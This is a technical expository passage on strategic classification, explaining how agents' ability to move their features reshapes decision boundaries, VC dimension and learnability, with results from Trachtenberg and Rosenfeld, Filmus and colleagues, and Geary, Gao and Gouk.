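Now suppose the rule rejects everything inside the square and accepts everything outside. Agents within 1 of a side can get out, so the rejected square shrinks to sides of length 8 and keeps its sharp corners. If one corner of the original square is at (0, 0) and two sides run along the axes, the boundary point (5, 0) shifts to (5, 1). The point (0.5, 0) would shift to (0.5, 1), but an agent there is only 0.5 from the left-hand side and can get out that way. The published boundary around (0.5, 0) therefore has no effect on the new boundary,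 which Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld call a wipeout. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both shift to (1, 1), the new corner. When boundary points merge like this, they can create a sharp corner even if the published boundary is smooth.

### How curvature changes

The curvature κ of a boundary at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best there. It is positive where the accepted region bulges outwards, negative where the rejected region does, and zero on a straight line. Movement adds α to the radius of an accepted bulge and takes α off the radius of a rejected one. In both cases the new curvature is

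κ / (1 + ακ).

The formula was already known from the study of offset curves, which run at a fixed distance from another curve. With α = 1 it gives these values:

| Published boundary | κ | Boundary after movement | New curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted disc of radius 2 | 0.5 | Accepted disc of radius 3 | 0.33 |
| Accepted disc of radius 0.1 | 10 | Accepted disc of radius 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Straight line | 0 | Straight line | 0 |
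| Rejected disc of radius 2 | −0.5 | Rejected disc of radius 1 | −1 |
| Rejected disc of radius 0.5 | −2 | None, since everyone gets in | none |

After movement, the accepted region's outward curvature never exceeds 1/α, however sharply the published region bulges. Anyone within α of an accepted point can move there and be accepted, so the new region is a union of balls of radius α, and such a union can't bend outwards more sharply than a single ball.

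Bulges of the rejected region have no such limit. As κ falls towards −1/α, the new boundary becomes ever sharper, and points with κ below −1/α vanish. Movement therefore smooths the bulges of the accepted region but sharpens those of the rejected region, although Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld had expected it to smooth boundaries. With more than two features, a boundary has a curvature in each direction. The formula applies to each curvature, and a point vanishes if any of them is below −1/α.

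The formula describes the boundary near a single point, so it doesn't account for other parts of the boundary. Movement can reduce the number of separate regions, because two accepted regions merge if the gap between them is narrower than 2α. In the plane, movement can also increase the number by splitting a rejected region. If a narrow strip joins two large rejected areas, every input in the strip can move to an accepted point, which leaves two separate rejected areas.

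### Regions that no published rule can produce

Since the accepted region after movement is a union of balls of radius α, many regions are out of reach. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld list four kinds:

- accepted regions too small to contain a ball of radius α;
- accepted strips narrower than 2α;
- accepted regions whose boundary curves outwards more sharply than 1/α;
- accepted regions with outward corners between straight edges.

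They also give a test for smooth boundaries. The test starts at a boundary point of the target region and moves a distance α straight into the region. If an agent who should stay out can reach the resulting point, no published rule produces the target region.

How much this matters depends on how α compares with the size of the region. Suppose a learner wants to let in exactly the agents who start inside the square with side 10. If α = 1, the best it can do without letting in outsiders is to publish the inner square with side 8. This leaves out only the tips of the corners, which make up less than 1% of the area. If α = 5, the only point it can accept without letting in outsiders is the centre, and the disc of agents who can reach that point leaves out 21% of the square. If α is greater than 5, every accepted point lets in some outsiders.

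The fourth kind depends on how we measure moves. If we measure a move by the larger of the changes in the two features, rather than by straight-line distance, an agent's neighbourhood is a square, and accepted squares grow into larger squares with sharp corners.

A target region that is a ball of radius 0.9α is an example of the first kind. Accepting only its centre lets in a ball of radius α. If agents are evenly spread in the plane, 81% of those who get in belong to the target region. With ten features, the share is 35%, because the volume of a ball grows with the tenth power of its radius.

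This affects universal approximators, classes that can approximate any decision region as closely as we like. They include neural networks of unlimited size, polynomial rules of unlimited degree and gradient boosting machines. Once agents can move, none of these classes can approximate a small accepted ball, because the strategic version of each classifier accepts a union of balls of radius α.

### How far accuracy can fall

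Some populations can be classified perfectly when agents stay put, but once agents can move, no rule is more accurate than rejecting everybody. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct such a population by surrounding each deserving agent with undeserving ones. In the plane, three undeserving agents form a tiny triangle around each deserving agent. Wherever the deserving agent moves, at least one of the three can reach the same point, so any rule that accepts the deserving agent also accepts at least one undeserving agent. Rejecting everybody is correct for 75% of agents, and no rule does better. With d features, the construction needs d + 1 undeserving agents for each deserving one, so the highest possible accuracy is (d + 1)/(d + 2).

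Their second population has balanced labels. Agents stand at the whole numbers along a line, and deserving and undeserving agents alternate. No rule can achieve an accuracy above

1/2 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For α = 1.5 the limit is 75%, and a learner can reach it by accepting only the points 2, 6, 10 and so on, if the odd numbers are deserving. Accepting 2 lets in the agents at 1, 2 and 3, two of whom deserve it, and keeps out the undeserving agent at 4. For α = 4.5 the limit is 60%, and for α = 49.5 it is 51%, barely better than tossing a coin.

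In both populations, agents with opposite labels are much closer together than the distance they can move. If the deserving and undeserving agents are more than 2α apart, the learner loses no accuracy, because it can accept the deserving agents' starting points and no undeserving agent can reach them.

Movement can also raise the highest accuracy that a limited base class can achieve. The bank's cut-off of 640, for example, makes no errors when applicants can add up to 20 points, but it would wrongly reject those scoring 620 to 639 if nobody could move.

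### From infinite VC dimension to zero

Different published rules can have the same strategic version, so the strategic class can be much simpler than the base class. For an extreme case, take a square grid of points in the plane with spacing α, and let H contain every classifier that accepts all the grid points. Classifiers in H can label the other points in any way, so H has infinite VC dimension. But every agent is within 0.71α of a grid point and can move to it, so every strategic classifier accepts all agents, and the strategic VC dimension is 0.

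Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove the same drop for classifiers that reject small discs around an arbitrary set of grid points. If the discs don't overlap and their radius is less than α, everyone inside them can get out. Like the savings rules earlier, these classes are unlearnable when inputs are fixed and learnable when they move. Here, however, learning is easy only because every rule in the class ends up accepting everyone, including all the undeserving agents, so the learner has nothing to choose.

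The dimension can also fall partway. One example, on the number line with α = 1, has four classifiers that each reject one interval and accept everything else.

| Rejected before movement | Agent at 0 | Agent at 1 | Rejected after movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 to 0.6 | reject | accept | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| 0.4 to 2.6 | accept | reject | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| −1 to 2 | reject | reject | 0 to 1 |
| 5 to 8 | accept | accept | 6 to 7 |

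Without movement, the class shatters the agents at 0 and 1. After movement, the rejected intervals no longer overlap, so no two classifiers reject the same agent, and the VC dimension falls from 2 to 1. In the earlier example, by contrast, the four accepted discs began to overlap as they grew.

### When complexity cannot fall

These drops depend on a fixed scale, such as the spacing of the grid. A class is closed under input scaling if stretching or shrinking any of its decision regions about the origin gives a classifier that is also in the class. Polynomial rules of a given degree have this property, as do most neural networks, because multiplying the first-layer weights by a constant is equivalent to rescaling the input. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that if such a class has finite VC dimension, its strategic VC dimension is at least as high. The proof scales up a shattered set along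 with the decision regions that shatter it.

1. Take k points that H shatters, and one classifier for each of the 2^k labellings.
2. Find the shortest distance from any of these points to acceptance by a classifier that rejects it. Call this distance c.
3. Stretch the points and the classifiers by a factor of (α + 1)/c. The stretched classifiers are still in H, and they label the stretched points as before.
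4. Every rejected point is now at least α + 1 away from acceptance, so nobody can gain by moving. The strategic class therefore shatters the k stretched points.

Step 2 requires c > 0, which holds if accepted regions include their boundaries. This condition fails for the classifiers that each reject a single real number, so their VC dimension can fall to 0 even though the class is closed under scaling.

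The same steps work for every k, so an infinite VC dimension stays infinite. Neural networks of unlimited size therefore remain unlearnable when agents can move, even though they are no longer universal. They can't produce a small accepted ball, but they can still label any number of agents in every possible way if the agents are far enough apart.

### Polygons and polytopes

For some classes, complexity can't rise either. Suppose H consists of the classifiers in the plane that reject the inside of a convex polygon with at most k vertices. Movement shifts each side inwards by α, which gives a smaller polygon with at most k vertices, or none at all if everybody can get out. So every strategic classifier is already in H, except the one that accepts everybody. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld extend this to polytopes, the higher-dimensional versions of polygons, with at most k vertices. Their argument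 has a gap, since shrinking can add vertices in three dimensions. For example, a pyramid on an oblong base becomes a roof shape, with a ridge in place of the apex. The argument works if k counts faces instead of vertices.

If the inside of a polytope is accepted, movement enlarges the accepted region and rounds its corners. Kupavskii (2020) proved in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes* that polytopes with at most k vertices in d dimensions have a VC dimension of at most 8d²k log₂ k. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that the strategic VC dimension is also of order kd² log k, so movement raises this bound by at most a constant factor. They prove this for moves measured by straight-line length, by the sum of the changes in each feature, and by the largest of those changes.

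In the plane, with straight-line distance, the enlarged region consists of a polygon with at most 2k corners and k discs, one around each original corner. The number of ways such regions can label m points is at most the product of the numbers for the polygon and for each disc, so the growth function stays polynomial. In three or more dimensions the edges also become round, which the published proof overlooks, but counting the polynomial conditions that describe the enlarged region still gives a bound of the same order. Modest increases like this one motivated the conjecture that Filmus and colleagues disproved.

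### Two experiments on random data

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also measured how movement changes typical non-linear rules. They drew random polynomial classifiers of degree 1 to 10 on a square with sides of length 200, and let agents move up to a distance α, which ranged from 2 to 40. For each classifier, they computed which agents would be accepted after moving and looked for the lowest-degree polynomial that fitted the new boundary well. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of degree and α.

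When agents could move only a little, the degree hardly changed. At larger distances it rose, because merging boundary points created sharp corners, which low-degree polynomials fit badly. At the largest distances, it still rose for simple classifiers but fell considerably for high-degree ones, because movement removed much of their boundary. The degree measures how complicated a single boundary is, so a rise doesn't show that the VC dimension of the class went up.

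The second experiment measured the highest accuracy that any rule could achieve. Each data set had 25 deserving and 25 undeserving agents, drawn from two bell-shaped clouds in the plane with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres ranged from 0 to 5, and agents could move by 0.5, 1 or 2. The sets were small because Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found no fast algorithm for this calculation. If nobody moves, an unrestricted rule can fit all 50 agents perfectly. With movement, the highest accuracy fell as the clouds got closer and as agents could move further. When the clouds overlapped heavily, it was still well above the accuracy of the best linear rule.

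These figures measure how well a rule can fit 50 known agents, not how well it would classify new ones. If the centres are 1 apart, the best rule for new agents is a straight line halfway between them, which classifies about 69% of them correctly. Movement doesn't reduce this accuracy, because the learner can publish the line shifted by α. The accuracy lost in the experiment therefore came from memorising the sample. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suggest that movement might prevent some overfitting.

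### Training a neural network against moving inputs

To train a classifier when agents can move, the learner has to predict which agents will be classified as positive after moving. There is a formula for this when the classifier is linear, since each agent moves straight to the boundary if it is close enough, but there is none for a neural network. An earlier method replaces the network's yes-or-no decision with its continuous score and moves each agent to increase the score minus the cost of moving. This can predict badly even for linear classifiers. If the cost is the squared distance, all agents move equally far in the same direction, so some overshoot the boundary and others stop short of it although they could have crossed it.

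Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, instead look for the cheapest move that gets the agent in. They had introduced this approach a year earlier in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025). Let h(z) be the network's score at z, where a positive score means acceptance. In their model acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the move has to cost less than 2. The method uses the expression

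c(x, z) + μ₁(γ − h(z)) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2),

where γ is a small positive margin and the multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ are never negative. The paper prints the middle term with the opposite sign, which would push agents away from acceptance. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts z to lower the expression and the multipliers to raise it. As long as the network rejects z, μ₁ grows and pushes z towards acceptance. If the cost exceeds 2, μ₂ grows and pulls z back towards x. At the end, the method checks that the move succeeds and is worth its cost, and otherwise leaves the agent at x.

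Because of this check, the method never reports a move that the agent couldn't profitably make, but it can miss moves because the search may get stuck. So if two methods both use the check, the one that finds more successful moves is more accurate. Geary and colleagues compared the new method with an older one on nine data sets, including bank customers, credit card defaults and house prices, using a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The new method found more successful moves on eight of them. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of borrower records, it found successful moves for 20.9% of the agents, compared with 5.0% for the older method.

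A good training rule needs more than better predictions, because adjusting the network's weights changes both the score at agents' current points and where the agents will move. The older training method ignores the change in where they move. Geary and colleagues account for it with the implicit function theorem. The lowest-cost successful move and the weights satisfy certain equations, and differentiating these equations shows how the move shifts when the weights change slightly, without retracing every step of the search.

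The table shows the percentage of correct decisions after the inputs move, for four ways of training the same network. "Older" and "new" refer to the method for predicting moves.

| Data set | Ignoring movement | Older moves | New moves | New moves and their response to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
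| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The full method is the sole winner on six of the nine data sets, and its lead exceeds the margins of error on only three (bank customer churn, Give Me Some Credit and houses). On the mobile data, it is more than 21 points behind the simpler method that uses the same predicted moves. Geary and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they write that it "consistently" does best. Training with the older predictions was worse than ignoring movement on six data sets, so a poor model of how agents move can give worse results than using no model.

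The accuracies are estimates, because the test used only moves that the two search methods found. If both methods missed a move that would get an undeserving agent accepted, the table counts that agent as correctly rejected, even though a real agent might have found the move.

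## Which mathematical descriptions guarantee that the strategic class stays learnable?

Most classifiers in practical use, such as linear rules, polynomials and neural networks of fixed size, turn an input into a decision through a fixed number of additions, multiplications, comparisons and perhaps exponentials. Within each class, only the numerical weights vary. The unlearnable examples lack this kind of description. Filmus and colleagues prove that if the base class and the neighbourhood system both have descriptions of this kind, the strategic class is learnable.

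### Formulas, parameters and definable classes

A formula over the reals with exp is a statement about real numbers built from variables, fixed numbers such as 20 or √2, addition, multiplication, the exponential function exp, and the comparisons < and =. It can combine simpler statements with "and", "or" and "not", and it can use the quantifiers "there is a real number y such that" and "for every real number y". Logarithms need no separate symbol, because y = log x means the same as exp(y) = x. Quantifiers always range over all real numbers, so a formula can't simply restrict a variable to whole numbers. A formula without exp is called a polynomial formula.

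Suppose inputs have l features. A base class H is definable with k parameters if one formula Φ_H(x, a) describes the whole class, where a stands for k real numbers. Each choice of a gives a classifier h_a, which accepts x exactly when Φ_H(x, a) is true, and H consists of all these classifiers. For linear classifiers, which accept half-spaces, the formula is

a₁x₁ + … + a_l x_l ≥ a_{l+1},

so k = l + 1. In the plane, that makes three parameters.

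A neighbourhood system is definable if one formula Φ_N(x, x′) is true exactly when x′ lies in N_x. If agents can move a straight-line distance of up to 1, the formula is

(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (x_l − x′_l)² ≤ 1.

The formula that describes the available moves has no parameters, because the moves don't depend on which classifier the learner publishes. They can depend on x, as long as the same formula covers every x.

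This last condition matters for classes too, because a definable class needs one formula of fixed length for all its classifiers. Each classifier in the hand-picked class on the line has a simple description, such as "x = 1.11 or x = 2.11" for the coded classifier that accepts only those two points. But these descriptions get longer as the number of accepted points grows, and the class contains classifiers with any number of points.

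### The strategic class has the same parameters

By the definition of a strategic classifier, h_a^N accepts x exactly when

there is a y such that Φ_N(x, y) and Φ_H(y, a).

This is again a formula over the reals with exp. The quantifier binds y, so the only free variables are the input x and the parameters a. The strategic class is therefore definable with the same k parameters as the base class.

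For the bank whose applicants can add up to 20 points, the formula is "there is a y such that x ≤ y ≤ x + 20 and y ≥ a". This is equivalent to x + 20 ≥ a, which is a cut-off with one parameter, like the published rule.

The proof for finitely many moves lists every reachable point, so it fails when moves are continuous. This argument depends instead on the number of parameters, which doesn't grow when inputs can move, so it works however many points are reachable.

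### Why few parameters mean few labellings

A class defined by few parameters can still be unlearnable, because a single real number has infinitely many digits. If a formula could extract the i-th binary digit of a real parameter a and assign it as the label of input i, varying a alone would produce every labelling of any number of inputs. The language of the formulas must therefore be too weak to express this digit extraction.

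A condition from logic called o-minimality rules this out. A language for the real numbers is o-minimal if every set of real numbers that a formula defines is a finite union of points and intervals. For example, the formula x² ≥ 2 defines two intervals. No formula in an o-minimal language defines the set of whole numbers, because that set consists of infinitely many separate points.

Polynomial formulas are o-minimal. Alfred Tarski proved that every polynomial formula is equivalent to one without quantifiers. With one variable, such a formula only compares finitely many polynomials with zero. Each nonconstant polynomial has finitely many roots and keeps the same sign between them, so the truth of the formula can change at only finitely many points. With exp, we can't always eliminate the quantifiers, and o-minimality is much harder to prove. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the reals with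 exp are also o-minimal.

Johnson and Laskowski (2009), in *Compression schemes, stable definable families, and o-minimal structures*, bounded the growth function of classes definable in an o-minimal language. A class definable with k parameters produces at most C·m^k labellings of m inputs, where C doesn't depend on m.

1. Fix an input x, and consider the values of a for which h_a accepts x. A formula defines this set of values, so it is a finite union of points and intervals.
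2. The number of endpoints may depend on x, but o-minimality implies that some number B limits it for all inputs at once.
3. Together, m inputs contribute at most Bm endpoints. These divide the line of possible parameter values into at most 2Bm + 1 pieces, which are the endpoints themselves and the open intervals around them.
4. Within a piece, no decision changes. The class therefore produces at most 2Bm + 1 labellings.

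For cut-offs, each score x contributes one endpoint, at a = x. The argument gives an upper bound of 2m + 1 labellings, but the true number is m + 1.

With more parameters, the proof removes them one at a time. When the others are fixed, the last parameter's effect on the m inputs depends only on a nearby endpoint and whether the parameter lies on it, just below it or just above it. We can identify the endpoint by the input it came from and its place among that input's endpoints. There are m choices of input, and the number of other possibilities doesn't depend on m. Each parameter therefore contributes a factor of m, and k parameters contribute m^k. For example, intervals on the line have two parameters, and their growth function, m(m + 1)/2 + 1, grows like m².

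### The general theorem and its unknown constant

Since the strategic class is definable with k parameters, its growth function is also at most C·m^k. For large m this is less than 2^m, so the strategic VC dimension is finite and the class is learnable. This is Main Theorem 2 of Filmus and colleagues. The growth-function bound for realizable ERM then gives a sample size of order

(k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε,

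where K depends on H and N and is essentially the logarithm of C. For very small ε, the term with k dominates, and it is the same whether or not inputs can move. In this bound, movement affects only K.

The theorem doesn't give a value for K. Wilkie's proof shows that the number of pieces is finite without giving a way to calculate it, so we know that B and C exist but not how large they are. Such results are common in the field. *Combinatorial Complexity in O-minimal Geometry* bounds how complicated arrangements of definable sets can be, and its bound also includes a constant that depends only on the definable family. Older results use an explicit algebraic measure instead.

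At realistic error margins, K could be the largest part of the bound. For half-planes, k is 3, so k log(1/ε) is about 9 when ε = 0.05. If K were 100, k log(1/ε) would equal K only when ε was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The coded points show that K has to depend on more than k and the VC dimension of H. For any fixed n, the class with n agents and 2^n coded classifiers is definable with one parameter, a. We number the classifiers and write "a = 1 and x is one of these points, or a = 2 and x is one of those points", and so on. The class has VC dimension 1, but its strategic class shatters n agents. So C·n must be at least 2^n, which makes C more than 52,000 when n = 20. Main Theorem 2 guarantees that definable classes stay learnable, but some of them become much harder to learn. The theorem does not cover the class that combines all n, because that class would need an infinitely long formula.

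The same theorem also shows that if every agent can move by up to r, the growth bound holds with the same constant C for every r. This is because we can treat r as an additional feature of the agent, so that "the distance from x to y is at most r" is a single formula that covers every r. By contrast, the coded class of Main Theorem 1 has infinite strategic VC dimension for every r.

### Explicit bounds for polynomial formulas

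When the formulas contain neither exp nor quantifiers, older results in algebra supply the missing numbers. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, dealt with classes whose inputs stay put. If the formula for the class contains s different polynomial conditions of degree at most d, they show that the VC dimension is at most

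2k log₂(8eds).

The proof fixes m inputs that the class shatters. Each condition then becomes a polynomial in the parameters alone, so there are at most ms polynomials. The decisions depend only on which of these polynomials are positive, zero or negative. By a 1968 theorem of Hugh Warren, M polynomials of degree d in k variables have at most (8edM/k)^k such sign patterns when M is at least k. The class produces all 2^m labellings of the inputs, so 2^m is at most this bound with M = ms, which limits m.

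Letting inputs move adds the phrase "there is a y such that" to the description of a classifier. We must remove this phrase before we can count sign patterns, and we can do so by quantifier elimination. For example, "there is a real y such that y² + a₁y + a₂ = 0" is true exactly when a₁² ≥ 4a₂. The new condition doesn't mention y, but its polynomial has degree 2 in the parameters a₁ and a₂, up from degree 1 in the original.

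Main Theorem 3 applies the same idea to the strategic class. Let D be an upper bound on both the number of polynomials in the formulas for H and N and the degrees of those polynomials. Filmus and colleagues prove that the strategic VC dimension is then at most of order k²l log D.

1. For each sampled input, the proof eliminates the l coordinates of y. The resulting statement is about the k parameters alone and contains at most D^{O(kl)} polynomials, of degree at most D^{O(l)}. The notation O(kl) stands for at most a constant times kl.
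2. For m inputs, this makes at most m·D^{O(kl)} polynomials.
3. Warren's bound raises the number of polynomials times their degree to the power k. The number of labellings is therefore at most (cm)^k·D^{O(k²l)} for some constant c. One factor k in the exponent comes from elimination and the other from Warren's bound.
4. If the strategic class shatters m inputs, this number is at least 2^m. Taking logarithms turns D^{O(k²l)} into k²l log D and shows that m is at most of this order.

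The corresponding sample size for realizable ERM is of order (k log(1/ε) + k²l log D + log(1/δ))/ε, with k²l log D replacing the unspecified K.

These bounds are loose. For half-planes without movement, the formula of Goldberg and Jerrum gives 32, but the VC dimension is 3. The gap can be much wider with movement. For example, polynomial rules of degree at most 3 with ten features have 286 coefficients, so k = 286. If agents can change each feature by up to a fixed amount, the two formulas contain 21 polynomials of degree at most 4, counting the coefficients as variables. With D = 21 × 4 = 84 and the constant factor set to 1, k²l log₂ D is about 5.2 million. Without movement, the VC dimension is 286. By the scaling argument of Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, movement can't lower it, but nobody has shown that movement raises it close to the upper bound. In the agnostic formula with ε = δ = 0.05,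 a VC dimension of 286 corresponds to about 116,000 examples, and one of 5.2 million to about 2 billion.

The bound's dependence on D is about right, because no general bound could grow more slowly than log D. The coded class for n agents on the line shows this. It has k = l = 1 and strategic VC dimension n, and its formula uses roughly (n + 1)·2^n linear conditions, so log₂ D is about n + log₂(n + 1). Any improvement must come from the factor k²l or from features of a particular class. For half-planes, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound.

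### Half-planes when some agents can move further

Filmus and colleagues apply Main Theorem 3 to half-planes with agents who differ in their resources. An agent at (x₁, x₂) can move a straight-line distance of up to max(x₂, 0). One polynomial formula describes all the neighbourhoods, because y is in the neighbourhood of x exactly when either x₂ ≥ 0 and the squared distance from x to y is at most x₂², or x₂ < 0 and y = x.

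Suppose the learner gives each agent the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and accepts those that score above 12. Moving a distance of 1 in the best direction raises the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5. Agents at (1, 2) and (5, −1) both score 11. The first can move a distance of 2, so it can raise its score to 21 and be accepted. The second can't move, so it is rejected.

In general, let a rule accept everyone with a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ > 0. An agent with x₂ ≥ 0 can raise its score by x₂√(a₁² + a₂²), so it gets in exactly when

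a₁x₁ + (a₂ + √(a₁² + a₂²))x₂ + a₃ > 0.

This rule is also linear, but with a different weight on x₂. Agents with x₂ < 0 face the published rule. The effective boundary therefore has two straight pieces that meet where x₂ = 0. In the example, the upper piece is 3x₁ + 9x₂ = 12, the lower piece is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12, and they meet at (4, 0).

This description lets us show that the strategic VC dimension is at most five, because a shattered set can contain at most three agents with x₂ < 0 and two with x₂ ≥ 0. The first limit holds because half-planes cannot shatter four points. For agents with x₂ ≥ 0, the new weight on x₂ is never negative, so any agent directly above an accepted one is also accepted. If two of these agents have the same first coordinate, no rule can accept only the lower one. Now suppose three of them have different first coordinates. If the middle one lies on or above the line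 through the other two, no rule can accept those two and reject it. If it lies below the line, no rule can accept it alone.

The general bound is weaker. With k = 3, l = 2 and five polynomials of degree at most 2, D is 10, so k²l log₂ D is about 60, again with the constant set to 1. But using the general bound requires no geometric insight, and it would still apply if the distance were another polynomial in x₁ and x₂.

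### Why the polygon example is no contradiction

Placing groups of agents far apart combines the polygons of Sundaram and colleagues into a single neighbourhood system, under which half-planes have infinite strategic VC dimension. Since half-planes are definable, Main Theorem 2 implies that this neighbourhood system is not definable.

A list of linear inequalities can define each polygon. But in the group of n agents, each polygon has 2^n corners, so the lists grow without limit as n grows, and no single formula of fixed length can describe all the polygons. The distances max(x₂, 0) also take infinitely many values, but one short formula covers them all.

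The strategic class stays learnable if the number of corners is limited. A half-plane overlaps a polygon exactly when it contains one of the polygon's corners, so an agent whose polygon has q corners has only q moves that matter. The bound for finitely many moves then applies, so the strategic VC dimension is at most of order log q. The number of corners needed to shatter n agents therefore grows exponentially with n, as in the polygon construction.

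Filmus and colleagues note that a definable system can still let the radius, the exponent of an ℓ_p distance or the costs of different changes depend on the agent's features x through a formula. It can also divide the inputs into finitely many definable regions and use a different formula in each. For example, each agent in the plane could have its own ellipse of reachable points. Three numbers determine an ellipse with a given centre, so we can add them to the agent's features and describe all the ellipses with one polynomial formula.

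### Explicit bounds with exp

Many distances between probability distributions involve logarithms, and many neural networks use exponentials. Main Theorem 4 gives bounds for these cases when the formulas are existential. An existential formula starts with "there are numbers y₁, …, y_f such that" and contains no other quantifiers. The rest of the formula must combine polynomial conditions and equations of the form z = exp(w), where z and w are variables. Two numbers measure how complicated such a formula is.

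- The format F is the number of variables, including those under the quantifier, plus the number of equations with exp.
- The degree D is the sum of the degrees of all the polynomials, plus the number of equations with exp.

Suppose tutoring helps students with lower marks more, and a student with mark x can raise it by up to exp(−x). The student can reach a mark y if there are numbers w and z such that w = −x, z = exp(w), y ≥ x and y ≤ x + z. This formula has four variables and one equation with exp, so its format is 5. It also has three polynomial conditions of degree 1, so its degree is 4.

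If existential formulas of format F and degree D describe both H and N, the strategic VC dimension is at most of order γ(F) log D, where the factor γ(F) depends only on the format. Realizable ERM needs a sample size of order

(k log(1/ε) + γ(F) log D + log(1/δ))/ε.

The bound is most useful for formulas with few variables and high degrees. For example, raising the exponent in rules of the form a₁x₁^1000 + a₂x₂ ≥ a₃ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 leaves the format unchanged and only about doubles log D.

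The proof follows the method of Johnson and Laskowski but has to explicitly count the pieces in a cell decomposition. A cell decomposition cuts a space into simple pieces that each lie entirely inside or entirely outside a given set. For the unit disc in the plane, we divide the horizontal axis at −1 and 1, which gives two points and three open intervals. The columns above the two outer intervals miss the disc and stay whole. The vertical lines at −1 and 1 each touch the disc at one point and split into three pieces. The middle column splits into the lower and upper arcs of the circle and the three regions below, between and above them, which brings the total to 13 pieces. Recent theorems limit the number of pieces for sets that involve exp, provided that exp is cut off outside some interval from −M to M.

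Filmus and colleagues return to the full exponential function by using the fact that the growth function concerns only finitely many inputs at a time. These inputs have finitely many labellings, and we can choose one parameter vector for each labelling. Whenever an existential formula accepts an input, some numbers y₁, …, y_f make it true. All these inputs, parameters and numbers lie between −M and M if M is large enough, and the bound on the pieces doesn't depend on M.

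If a formula uses "for every" instead of "there is", we would have to check infinitely many values, and there may be no single M that is enough. For example, a cautious lender might accept an applicant only if a score based on exp is positive at every point within distance r. Main Theorem 2 covers such rules, but Main Theorem 4 gives an explicit bound only if we can rewrite them as existential formulas of known size.

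The theorem guarantees that γ is computable but doesn't give it explicitly, so we can't calculate a sample size from it. Filmus and colleagues also say that the dependence on the format comes from general theorems about cell decomposition and is unlikely to be optimal for learning.

### What the theorems cover

The table lists some common classes and neighbourhood systems. Any class in it can go with any neighbourhood system that applies to the same kind of input.

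| Class or neighbourhood system | How a formula describes it | Does it need exp? |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial rules of fixed degree | One inequality, with the coefficients as parameters | No |
| Decision trees of fixed depth with polynomial tests | Finitely many tree shapes, each a combination of inequalities | No |
| ReLU networks of fixed architecture | Sums, products and max(t, 0) | No |
| Networks of fixed architecture with sigmoid, tanh or softplus units | Sums, products and exponentials | Yes |
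| Moves of limited ℓ_p length | Sum of the p-th powers of the changes in the features | Not for p = 1, 2 or ∞ |
| Limited KL divergence between distributions on finitely many categories | Sum of terms with logarithms | Yes |
| Limited earth mover's distance on finitely many categories | A transport plan with linear costs | No |

The ℓ_p length measures a move by adding up the p-th powers of the changes. For p = 2, it gives ordinary distance. For other values of p, a formula can express t^p as exp(p log t) when t is positive, so p can be 0.5, for instance, which favours moves that change only a few features.

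The theorems require a fixed number of parameters k, so they apply to trees and networks only if their size is fixed. A network's parameters are its weights, and a given architecture has a fixed number of them.

The last two rows of the table concern agents whose inputs are distributions. For example, a business might report how its revenue divides between several activities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true shares x to the reported shares y is the sum of x_i log(x_i/y_i) over the activities. It is infinite if the business reports a share of zero for an activity it actually does. If the divergence can be at most 1, a business with two equal activities could report a share as low as 3.5% for one of them, but not zero.

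The earth mover's distance instead measures how much revenue the business reassigns and how far. Suppose there are three activities, with a distance of 1 between neighbouring ones and 2 between the first and the third. Shifting 30% of revenue from the first to the third then gives a distance of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In the formula, x can move to y if there is a plan, with one entry for each pair of activities, that turns x into y within the permitted distance. "There is" introduces a quantifier, so Main Theorem 3 doesn't apply as stated. But quantifier elimination can remove the plan's l² entries together with the coordinates of y, which gives a bound of order k²l² log D.

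### Whole numbers and repeating patterns

The guarantee fails if the language includes the fractional part of a number, even when the class and the moves both have short formulas. Lemma 9.1 of Filmus and colleagues gives a counterexample, using the class described earlier whose rules accept the points y + {√2·a·y}, where braces denote the fractional part. The class has only one parameter, the whole number a, but it becomes unlearnable when agents can move by up to a fixed distance r below 1/2.

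The formula for this class has to require that y and a are whole numbers, so it includes the conditions {y} = 0 and {a} = 0. These conditions define infinitely many separate points, so the language isn't o-minimal, and Johnson and Laskowski's argument fails at its first step. For r = 1/4, infinitely many whole-number values of a, including 1 and 4, give rules that let in the agent at 1.5. Some values of a between any two of these don't, so the set of suitable parameters has infinitely many endpoints.

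To shatter n agents, the proof places them at b + 1/2 for whole numbers b that grow quickly. Let t stand for {√2·a}, which comes arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1 as a varies. The agent at b + 1/2 gets in when {b·t} is within r of 1/2. For example, with r = 1/4, we can start with b = 1. This agent gets in when t is between 1/4 and 3/4 and stays out when t is below 1/4. Both ranges are at least 1/4 long. If the next b is 9, then {9t} runs through all values from 0 to 1 within each range, so we can let the second agent in or keep it out whether or not the first gets in. The ranges of t for all four combinations are at least 1/36 long, so b = 73 works for the third agent. The agents stand at 1.5, 9.5, 73.5 and so on, each about eight times as far out as the one before.

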